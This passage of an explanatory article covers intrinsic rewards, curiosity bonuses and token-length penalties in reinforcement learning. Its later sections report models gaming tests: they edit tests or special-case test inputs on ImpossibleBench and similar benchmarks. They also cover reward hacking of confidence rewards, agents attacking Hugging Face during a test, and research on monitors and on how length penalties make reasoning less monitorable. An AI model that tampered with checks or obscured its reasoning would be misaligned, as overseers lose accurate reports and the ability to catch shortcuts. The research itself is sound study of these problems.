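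| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Birds rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because their faulty model kept predicting worms where they had found them before. Random movement did better, and systematic searching did better still. Singh and colleagues think the main use of intrinsic reward is to compensate for an agent's limitations. If an agent had unlimited time in a stable world and a learning method that could find the best policy, rewarding it for fitness alone would be enough.

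Barto bases his continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic reward on these results, since the search rewarded eating and playing with boxes for the same reason. Singh and colleagues add that even sex only predicts reproductive success, so in a strict sense every built-in reward is intrinsic. The experiments are good evidence that such rewards can help, but weaker evidence about how curiosity evolved, because the researchers supplied the recency term themselves, expecting it to encourage exploration.

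Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, favour a theory in which an animal's ultimate objective is to keep its future actions and experiences as varied as possible. Eating serves this objective, because a starved animal has no options left. They illustrate the theory with the simulated Ant, which settled into running right when rewarded for speed in that direction, but walked, jumped and turned when rewarded for variety. They also cite rats that prefer exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food. Singh and colleagues can also explain this preference, since a taste for exploring that evolved because it helped animals survive would still operate when food is plentiful.

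### Paying for surprise

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a model that predicts what will happen next and rewarding the agent when the model is wrong. A large error suggests unfamiliar territory. Pathak and colleagues made this work with images by using

bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The features are a short list of numbers that a neural network extracts from each image. The double bars stand for the distance between two such lists, and η scales the bonus. Suppose η is 1 and the actual features after a step are (3, 1). An inexperienced agent that predicts (1, 1) gets a bonus of 4/2 = 2. After some practice it predicts (2.5, 1), and the bonus falls to 0.25/2 = 0.125.

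An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting every pixel would stare indefinitely at leaves moving in a breeze, because it could never predict their movement. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the feature network to look at the images before and after an action and guess which action the agent took. The leaves don't help with that guess, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

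Agents with this bonus always learned to find the vest when they started 270 steps away, while agents without a bonus never did. The curious agents still succeeded when white noise covered 40 per cent of the image. From 350 steps away, they succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, presumably two of the three runs per method, while agents that predicted pixels always failed.

Curious agents also played Super Mario Bros with no reward from the game. They crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early limits what an agent gets to see. They couldn't get past a pit that required 15 to 20 precisely ordered key presses. On the third level, agents trained on the first covered an average distance of 319 without further training but only 97 after training there as well. They had reached an obstacle they couldn't pass, and everything before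 it had become familiar, so they received almost no curiosity bonus and their policy deteriorated.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction of the future with an arbitrary puzzle. They took a neural network f with random, fixed settings and trained a second network, g, to imitate its output on everything the agent sees. The bonus for an image x is the imitation error:

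bonus = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f has no meaning, but g matches it well only on images like those g was trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player collects keys and treasure in underground rooms. An agent pressing buttons at random leaves the first room once every few million steps. The table gives average final scores on six games with scarce rewards. The middle column shows scores for agents that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next image's features.

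| Game | No bonus | Prediction of the next image | Random network | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The gains were large on three games and small or absent on the others. These scores are now out of date, since DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the Atari test set in 2020. Better learning algorithms also contributed to the progress. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same strong base agent and found that an older one based on estimated visit counts matched the newer ones on Montezuma's Revenge. It tested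 the random-network bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used with it.

In one of those techniques, the agent stops counting future external reward when the game ends but continues to count future curiosity bonuses, because it can still see new places in the next game. This makes it more willing to attempt a dangerous jump. If external reward also carried over, the agent could collect some points near the start, deliberately lose and repeat.

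Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often took risks such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The researchers suggest that these moments stay novel because they are hard to survive and so remain rare in an agent's experience. This behavior is harmless in a game, but a robot with the same novelty bonus would need an extrinsic penalty for near misses.

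### The noisy television

A bonus for prediction errors fails when the agent finds something it can never predict. The standard example is a television showing random static. A simpler one is an agent that can either walk down a new corridor or watch someone toss a coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. The corridor is harder to predict at first, but each visit halves the error. In the table, progress is how much the error falls after the agent learns from that visit.

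| Visit | Corridor error | Corridor progress | Coin error | Coin progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers the corridor for the first four visits. From the sixth visit onwards, the coin gives more reward than the corridor, and it eventually gives more than every other place the agent can learn to predict. The agent ends up watching the coin, although it has nothing left to learn there.

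This happened to the agents in the middle column of the games table. In Montezuma's Revenge, they went back and forth between two rooms. The test software sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway can't predict whether one more step will take it through. The agents received a bonus for that uncertainty indefinitely, and they scored 400, compared with 2,497 for agents without curiosity.

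Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the world, a model with too little information or capacity, and poor training. Only a lack of experience is a reason to explore. Their random-network bonus avoids errors caused by randomness, because f always gives the same output for the same image. An agent watching coin flips soon becomes familiar with both faces. Static is harder because no two frames are identical, so the bonus fades only if g learns to treat new frames like old ones. Pathak and colleagues' features exclude static that the agent can't affect, but an agent with a remote control might still get stuck watching the screen, because the picture would then help reveal which button it had pressed.

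Rewarding progress instead of error avoids the trap in principle, since predictions of the coin never improve. Schmidhuber also proposed this in 1991, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues still knew of no practical way to measure progress. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes two more recent approximations. One compares the model's current error with that of an older, slowly updated copy, and the other learns how much error to expect and rewards only deviations from it. Another approach trains several models and rewards the agent when they disagree, as *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) explains. On the coin they all come to predict 0.5, so the disagreement disappears even though every model is still wrong.

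### When a bonus replaces the task

Even a bonus that measures novelty perfectly can distract an agent if novelty never runs out. *Goal Hijacking*, a blog post, compares the value of finishing a task, which ends the episode, with the value of collecting bonuses for ever. Suppose an agent can finish in three steps for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A side room pays a bonus of 1 on every step the agent stays there, which is worth

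1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10

The agent stays in the side room and never finishes, even though it could collect some bonuses first and finish later. Waiting one step reduces the value of finishing from 8.1 to 7.29, a loss of 0.81, and the bonus of 1 is larger than that loss every time the agent reconsiders.

The designer can prevent this by setting u below 0.81, but the right weight depends on how far away the goal is. If the goal takes 20 steps to reach, its reward is worth only 0.9¹⁹ × 10 = 1.35 at the start, and any u above 0.135 keeps the agent in the side room. Even a small curiosity bonus can therefore keep the agent from a distant goal, which is the case where curiosity is most useful.

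A bonus that fades is safer. If it halves with each step in the room, the agent collects the initial 1 and then leaves to finish the task, because another step would add only 0.5 and lose 0.81. A novelty bonus normally fades like this in a limited space, but in a large enough world the agent can keep finding new places. Some safety researchers also worry that curiosity would motivate a capable agent to seek control over its surroundings.

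Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add a reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for each move from s to s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the side room has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0. Entering the room then gives a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, each further step there gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and leaving gives 0 − 1 = −1. If the agent enters and leaves on the next step, the discounted total is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If it stays forever, the total is 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The terms cancel for any other path too, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The bonus can still speed up learning. If the potential rises towards the goal, the agent gets an immediate signal for moving in the right direction.

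Keramati and Gutkin's reward for hunger has nearly the same form, with the drive as a negative potential, but it lacks the factor γ. With γ, the rewards would add up to the initial drive whatever the animal did, so the animal would have no reason to eat.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can achieve. Singh and colleagues point out that the effect of shaping disappears as learning continues. In the experiment with boxes, a shaping reward would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived. The bird's faulty model made a bad plan look best, so the bird needed a reward that permanently changed its behavior, which shaping could not provide. Ordinary curiosity bonuses can do this because they depend on the agent's history and don't cancel out, so they lack the guarantee.

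### Adjusting the weight

Most designers choose u by trial and error and keep it fixed. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to set a different weight in each state. The agent learns from

reward = external reward + α × β(s) × curiosity bonus

where α is a fixed scale of 0.001 and the network's output β(s) can range from 0.1 to 2. The network adjusts β to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the external reward that the agent goes on to collect. If surprises near a locked door tend to come before success and surprises in a side room don't, β rises at the door and falls in the room.

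Nguyen and Nguyen tested an adaptive curiosity weight, β, on five small grid tasks, such as fetching a key to open a door, and ran each task five times. They compared it with no curiosity and with fixed weights from 0.1 to 2. On four tasks, the adaptive agents learned faster early on and varied less between runs. In two of the tasks whose weights they examined in detail, β had fallen close to its minimum by the end of training, when the agent no longer needed to explore.

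On the fifth task, a large empty room with a distant goal, the adaptive weight gave no clear advantage. The agent received no external reward on nearly every attempt, so the bonus had almost nothing to correlate with, and β stayed near its starting value. The method can therefore help an agent that succeeds occasionally, but it doesn't help an agent find its first success, which is what designers add curiosity for. The correlation can also mislead, because the agent passes through states near the goal before it succeeds, whether or not exploring them helped.

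The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the results are learning curves without a table of scores. It is also unclear whether the fixed weights, like the adaptive one, were multiplied by 0.001. If they weren't, the adaptive weight never exceeded 0.002, a fiftieth of the smallest fixed weight, and a much smaller fixed weight might have worked just as well.

Other methods adjust curiosity for the agent as a whole. Agent57 learned to choose among policies that weight curiosity differently. Nguyen and Nguyen also describe Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, which treats the balance between extrinsic and intrinsic reward as a constraint and suppresses exploration once it is no longer needed, much as a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for damage.

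### Confidence as a reward for language models

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, which requires someone to supply the answers. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, introduces Intuitor, a method that instead rewards a model for self-certainty. This measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread, averaged over the response. With only two possible tokens, a 50:50 split scores 0, a 90:10 split scores 0.51 and a 99:1 split scores 1.61.

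Intuitor roughly matched training with correct answers on mathematics benchmarks and generalised better to writing code. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so rewarding confidence can strengthen reasoning that already works some of the time. But the confidence score doesn't depend on correctness, so a 99:1 split between two tokens scores 1.61 whichever token is correct. When Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model assign the scores, the model in training learned to end its answers with an extra problem it had already solved. Its reward rose while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model, which changes along with the responses, prevented this in their experiments.

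Other researchers found that the gains may not last. *No Free Lunch* (2025), by Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues, reports that several internal rewards improved untuned models early in training, but performance later fell below its starting level. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model when its answer matched the majority of its own answers. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed under prolonged training, because a model can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

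Runpeng Dai and colleagues' *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, rewards almost the opposite of confidence, adding one bonus for responses that the model itself finds unlikely and another for disagreement among several critics. It improved scores by about 3 points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Unlike Intuitor, it keeps the external reward for correct answers, so a strange but wrong response still misses the main reward. The designer has to keep the bonuses small enough that they don't outweigh that reward.

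## Language models that pay for every token of reasoning

A language model rewarded only for correct answers gets the same reward whether it reasons for 500 tokens or 10,000, so it has no incentive to avoid extra tokens, which use computing time and keep the user waiting. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden et al., 2025) reports that two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote more than 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?" because they kept retracing the same first steps.

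Long reasoning also tends to go with worse answers. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), models answered each mathematics question several times. The answers with the shortest reasoning were on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than answers picked at random. Cutting reasoning short wouldn't necessarily produce the same gain, because a model may reason longest when it is already failing to solve the problem.

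Many developers therefore charge the model for its tokens. Reasoning uses up computation, so tokens are an intrinsic cost, and the simplest reward is

reward = correct − β × tokens

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the cost weight β (beta) is the price of a token.

### One price for every problem

A flat penalty per token is the same for easy and hard problems. Suppose a model can reason for 1,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, with the following results.

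| Problem | Chance of success at the three lengths | Expected reward at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | Expected reward at 0.10 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95%, 97%, 98% | 0.90, 0.77, 0.58 | 0.85, 0.57, 0.18 |
| Hard | 15%, 40%, 70% | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.00, −0.10 |

With the lower penalty per token, the model does best by answering the easy problem quickly and working through the hard one. With the higher penalty, it does best by guessing quickly at the hard problem, which lowers its chance of solving it from 70 to 15 per cent. *PACE* (2026) criticises uniform penalties for shortening reasoning indiscriminately in this way.

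The developers of the Kimi k1.5 model avoided choosing an absolute price by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula as

length score = 0.5 − (tokens − fewest tokens) ÷ (most tokens − fewest tokens)

A correct answer earns 1 plus a weight times a length score, which compares its length with that of other attempts at the same problem. Correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens get length scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Attempts of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens get the same scores, so the designer doesn't need to know how many tokens a problem takes. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. However, the reward always favors shorter answers, because the shortest correct attempt always scores best.

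### A target length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with random targets between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = correct − 0.0003 × |target − tokens|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. A correct answer that misses by 3,400 tokens scores −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. After training, the average length on mathematics problems was within about 3 per cent of the target, though individual answers varied more, with a root-mean-square error of about 18 per cent. On other subjects, the average was 20 to 40 per cent off. The model was about 1 percentage point less accurate than a version trained without length targets.

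An exact target wastes tokens on easy problems, so Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version called L1-Max, which treats the target as a maximum:

reward = correct × (0.5 + α × (target − tokens)), kept between 0 and 1

If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer at the limit earns 0.5 and one that finishes 1,000 tokens early earns 0.8. Finishing about 1,667 tokens early earns the full 1, and finishing even earlier adds nothing. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the version without length targets, often with as few as half the tokens of the exact version. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial model trained on both rewards, for about 300 steps with exact targets and then about 100 with maximum ones.

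Users of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) choose a level of effort instead of a number of tokens. In training, each level has its own penalty per token, which falls exponentially as the level rises. This can make equal steps in effort add equal lengths of reasoning. Suppose that each further 1,000 tokens halves the amount that another token adds to the chance of success. The model should stop when that amount equals the penalty per token, so the best length for its reasoning grows by 1,000 tokens each time the penalty halves. However, the total penalty is capped, and a response that has reached the cap can continue without further penalty.

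Length targets and effort levels both depend on the user to judge how hard a problem is before the model has tried it.

### A price that follows difficulty

Xiang and colleagues estimate difficulty during training instead. The model attempts each problem several times, and the share of correct attempts, the solve rate, sets the price:

reward = correct − β × tokens × solve rate

The solve rate in this formula never falls below 1 divided by the number of attempts, so even a problem that the model never solves carries a small charge. (The paper's abstract describes the penalty as scaling "inversely" with the solve rate, but its formula charges more when the solve rate is higher.)

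Suppose the full penalty is 0.10 per 1,000 tokens, the level at which the model in the table above guessed at the hard problem, and that it is multiplied by the model's solve rate. A model that guesses solves the problem 15 per cent of the time, so its penalty is only 0.015 per 1,000 tokens. The three lengths then score about 0.14, 0.34 and 0.58, and the longest is best. Once the model reasons at length and solves the problem 70 per cent of the time, the penalty rises to 0.07 and the scores become 0.08, 0.12 and 0.14, so the longest is still best. On the easy problem the penalty stays close to 0.10, so the model keeps its answers short. Its effort increases with difficulty, much as motivational intensity theory predicts for people.

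The trained model used about 500 tokens on the easiest problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and nearly 3,000 on the hardest. Across three test sets, it used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30 per cent of problems as on the easiest 30 per cent. The ratio was 2.41 before training with the penalty, and 1.01 for the version of L1 with exact targets. The table shows the effect on DeepScaleR-1.5B, the small model that Xiang and colleagues started from.

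| Test | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81%, 80% | 2,326, 646 | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 47%, 51% | 3,309, 2,107 | 36% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22%, 24% | 3,906, 2,254 | 42% |

The gains in accuracy may be partly an artefact of the test, which stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on the AIME problems, so it must often have been cut off before it finished.

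It is also unclear how much the solve rate contributed. Xiang and colleagues set β at one ten-millionth, so the penalty for 10,000 tokens is at most 0.001, while a correct answer earns 1. The penalty probably had a large effect because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem and usually divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every attempt is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division magnifies that difference however small the penalty is. If some attempts fail, the difference in reward between right and wrong answers far exceeds the penalty. A penalty this small would therefore mostly affect problems that the model always solves or never solves, even if it did not depend on the solve rate. In a test with another model, cutting β to a tenth raised the average length on MATH-500 only from 679 to 1,063 tokens, which fits this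 explanation. A rival model with a fixed penalty on correct answers reached a ratio of 4.57, not far below 5.35, though its training also differed in other ways.

Several methods from 2026 refine the idea:

- *PACE* also ties the penalty to the share of attempts that succeed. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by a power of the solve rate. If the power is 2, a problem that the model solves half the time carries a quarter of the full penalty. Responses that reach the maximum length without finishing always pay in full, which discourages the model from rambling through problems it can't solve.
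- Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, charge for length only on problems that the model has mastered and has already solved more briefly. Responses became 20 to 40 per cent shorter, with comparable or higher accuracy.
- *Shorten After You're Right* (2026) waits until accuracy is rising steadily, then charges only correct answers that are well above the shortest correct length. This saved 33 per cent of tokens on mathematics without lowering performance.
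- *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) varies the penalty within a response, according to what each chunk of reasoning is for.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) replaces the per-token penalty with a shared token limit. For example, the model has to solve three problems within a total of 5,120 tokens. Tokens used on the first problem aren't available for the third, so the model still has an incentive to use fewer tokens on easy problems. The paper reports better results than explicit length penalties gave.

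### The cheapest route to the reward

Penalizing effort makes a shortcut more attractive to an agent whenever the shortcut takes less work. Suppose an agent receives a reward of R when a program passes its tests, minus 1 for each unit of effort. Repairing the program takes 8 units, and tampering with the tests takes 1. If both are sure to work, the agent scores R − 8 by repairing the program and R − 1 by tampering with the tests. Tampering scores 7 more, however large R is.

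If honest work succeeds only half the time, it scores R/2 − 8 on average, and the shortcut's lead grows to R/2 + 7. That lead is 17 for a reward of 20 and 57 for a reward of 100. Raising the reward to make the agent persist at a hard task therefore also makes cheating more attractive.

If p is the chance that honest work succeeds and w is the cost weight, the general formula is

shortcut's lead = (1 − p) × R + 7w

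The term (1 − p) × R comes from rewarding only the outcome, so it remains even without a penalty on effort. The term 7w comes from that penalty. With a reward of 20 and a 50% chance of succeeding honestly, removing the penalty reduces the advantage of cheating from 17 to 10, so the agent still does better by cheating.

Scaling the token penalty by the solve rate, so that w equals p, helps a little on hard tasks. If honest work succeeds one time in ten and the reward is 20, the shortcut leads by 18 + 7 = 25 under the full penalty and by 18 + 0.7 = 18.7 under the scaled one. But the solve rate counts every attempt that passes the tests, including the ones that cheat. As cheating spreads, the solve rate on a hard task rises, and the penalty rises with it, which puts honest work at a further disadvantage.

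A penalty can offset the shortcut's advantage if the designer detects the shortcut often enough. Suppose the designer detects it 10 per cent of the time and the agent keeps its reward either way. The expected penalty is then a tenth of the full penalty, so the full penalty has to exceed 70 when both routes are certain to earn the reward. If honest work succeeds only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 170 for a reward of 20 and 570 for a reward of 100. Doubling the detection rate halves these minimum penalties.

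Designers can also reduce the advantage of shortcuts by rewarding an agent for reporting that it can't do a task. Some researchers have suggested tying the search for shortcuts to a harmless motive.

### How often models take shortcuts

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding problems whose tests contradict the written task. It alters tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software projects. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, so a test might require 5 where the correct answer is 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The instructions tell models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so a model can pass only by cheating.

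Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that handled the test inputs differently from other inputs.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, including to stop and explain any faulty test | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
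| An option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Repeated submissions with feedback on failures | Average of all models, conflicting SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. The option to call for a human reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in OpenAI's models.

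On an impossible task p is zero, so the formula puts the shortcut ahead of honest work by the full reward plus any effort saved. Cheating rose after models received feedback that their honest attempts were failing, which fits the formula. Otherwise the formula predicts far too much cheating. Rewording the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent, without making honest work more likely to pass or making it harder to cheat. The models also received no reward during the test. The results show habits from earlier training, which evidently include following instructions as well as passing tests.

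Cheating rates differ widely between later benchmarks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found cheating rates among seven agents from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt about the validity of results lowered cheating by only about 6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the first benchmark, but its close successor had the highest rate on the second, so these rates depend heavily on which loopholes a test offers.

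For the same reason, trends over time are hard to interpret. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally increased from one model release to the next before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It presents this as a description of the results, not an intrinsic property of the models, because the number of exploitable loopholes varied between tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), by contrast, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users reported in earlier ones.

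*Coding or Cheating?* also offers some support for what the formula implies about difficulty. It ran eight models three times each on twenty coding tasks. More of the models tended to cheat on tasks at the limit of what they could solve.

### Separating the two causes

None of these benchmarks can show whether length penalties cause cheating, because they compare finished models whose training differed in many ways. Experiments that follow a model through training are more informative.

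Rewarding outcomes is enough to produce shortcuts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several small models on rewards that a program could check, and they began to cheat at about the point where their true performance levelled off or dropped. An agent whose honest work has stopped improving has more to gain from a shortcut, although the cheating could also have caused the drop in true performance. The models cheated less on harder programming problems, probably because cheating was also harder there, so difficulty encourages cheating only if the shortcut stays easy.

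Rewarding outcomes can also shorten reasoning without a length penalty, so short reasoning alone doesn't show that a developer used one. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model rewarded for labelling content correctly. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 as it learned to go straight to the label.

Length penalties could still make matters worse, because they favour strategies that need little reasoning, which include many shortcuts. Wang et al. (2026), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, found that a model exploiting a loophole can get a high reward with only a small part of its reasoning, while honest solutions need more. They used this difference to detect cheating, and in mathematics their method did over 65 per cent better than their strongest monitor that read the model's reasoning.

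Direct evidence that length penalties cause shortcuts is scarcer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which models had to keep their word count down and learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so this presumably lowered the measured count. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds lowered an agent's success rate at the end of training from 83 to 75 per cent, perhaps because the agent learned to act before it had evidence. A blog post, *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, reports some laziness and shortcut-taking in small models trained with a length penalty, but nothing that its writers found too concerning. A more decisive experiment would be to train copies of one model on tasks with a known loophole, each with a different penalty per token, and count how often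 each copy cheats.

Models can also put a lot of effort into cheating. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. No penalty on effort is known to have caused the attack.

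### Whether shorter reasoning stays readable

The penalty needed to deter a shortcut depends on how often someone detects it. In the simplest case, if the detection rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the penalty has to rise from 70 to 140. A person or another model can detect shortcuts by reading the reasoning, and according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can work far better than watching only actions and answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, warned that rewarding models for shorter reasoning might make the reasoning a less faithful record of how they reach decisions.

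Later experiments support part of this warning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models with a hard cut-off, a target length or the penalty that compares attempts with each other, then tested whether reading a model's reasoning helped another model predict its answers to related questions. It helped significantly less in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which makes them hard to predict even when their reasoning explains their answers well. In one case, though, the reasoning became 65 per cent shorter and slightly more useful for prediction.

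Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted influences in the questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. A monitor could usually still tell from the shortened reasoning when the remark had changed the answer. But the tightest target, 512 tokens, lowered one model's score on the medical questions from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended on how much the reasoning had shrunk from its original length. A model that had always reasoned briefly could be easier to monitor than one that had cut back severely, even if the second model still wrote more.

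*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measured a smaller decline in a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. An AI judge rated how complete and understandable the model's reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. Training with a length penalty lowered the average score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training designed to make the reasoning more informative recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in tokens.

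Two other experiments tested models on questions containing misleading or helpful hints and reached different results. Little (2026), in *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, found that after training with a length penalty, hints influenced two models' answers about as much as before, but a monitor detected that influence less often. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports that reasoning became more faithful in its own test with hints. Both experiments used Qwen3-4B, so the difference probably comes from the training or the tests. Little points out that a developer who checks only accuracy and token counts would see a success and miss that the influence of hints had become harder to detect.

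Shorter reasoning may also contain less checking. Under Xiang and colleagues' penalty, responses became about half as long, while the number of phrases in which the model checked its work fell by two thirds, from 7.1 to 2.4 per response. Some of the lost checks were surely redundant, but checks can also help a reader notice a mistake.

The method in *Thinking Without Words* (2026) saves tokens by replacing written reasoning with sequences from a reserved set of symbols. A human monitor can't read these sequences directly.

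## LeCun's hard-wired discomfort and Byrnes's objection

The language models above earn a reward when something outside them accepts their answers. LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that needs no external reward because its basic goals are built in, like hunger and pain in an animal. In a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared the paper to setting out the principles of rockets without the details of how to build one.

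### How the agent plans

LeCun's agent has six parts. Perception estimates the state of the world from the sensors. The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to. The cost module scores each state with a single number, which LeCun calls the energy, that measures the agent's discomfort. A short-term memory stores states and their scores, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task.

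The cost module adds two kinds of score:

discomfort = weighted sum of built-in scores + weighted sum of the critic's predictions

The built-in scores make up the Intrinsic Cost module, which measures discomfort in its input state. Pleasure counts as low or negative discomfort. The critic predicts the module's future output.

Suppose a robot with a low battery has a parcel to deliver. The actor proposes going straight to the customer, and the world model predicts the next three states. The cost module scores them 2, 5 and 9, a total of 16. The actor then looks for a plan with a lower total. Every part of the agent is differentiable, so the robot can calculate how a slight change in any action would change the total, and improve the plan through many such changes. If the options are distinct, such as turning left or right, it may have to search through them instead. The actor finds that recharging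 first would score 4, 1 and 1, a total of 6. The robot takes only the first step towards the charger, stores the states and scores, and plans again from its new position.

Engineers call this method model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, unlike the classical one, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has to act to find out what reward it will get. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that LeCun's agent can predict the cost of an action without taking it. A self-driving car, for example, could predict a skid instead of skidding thousands of times in training.

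Planning is slow, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. In LeCun's design, the agent therefore trains a faster policy to copy plans it has already worked out. This policy then acts without using the world model or the cost module, much like a habit.

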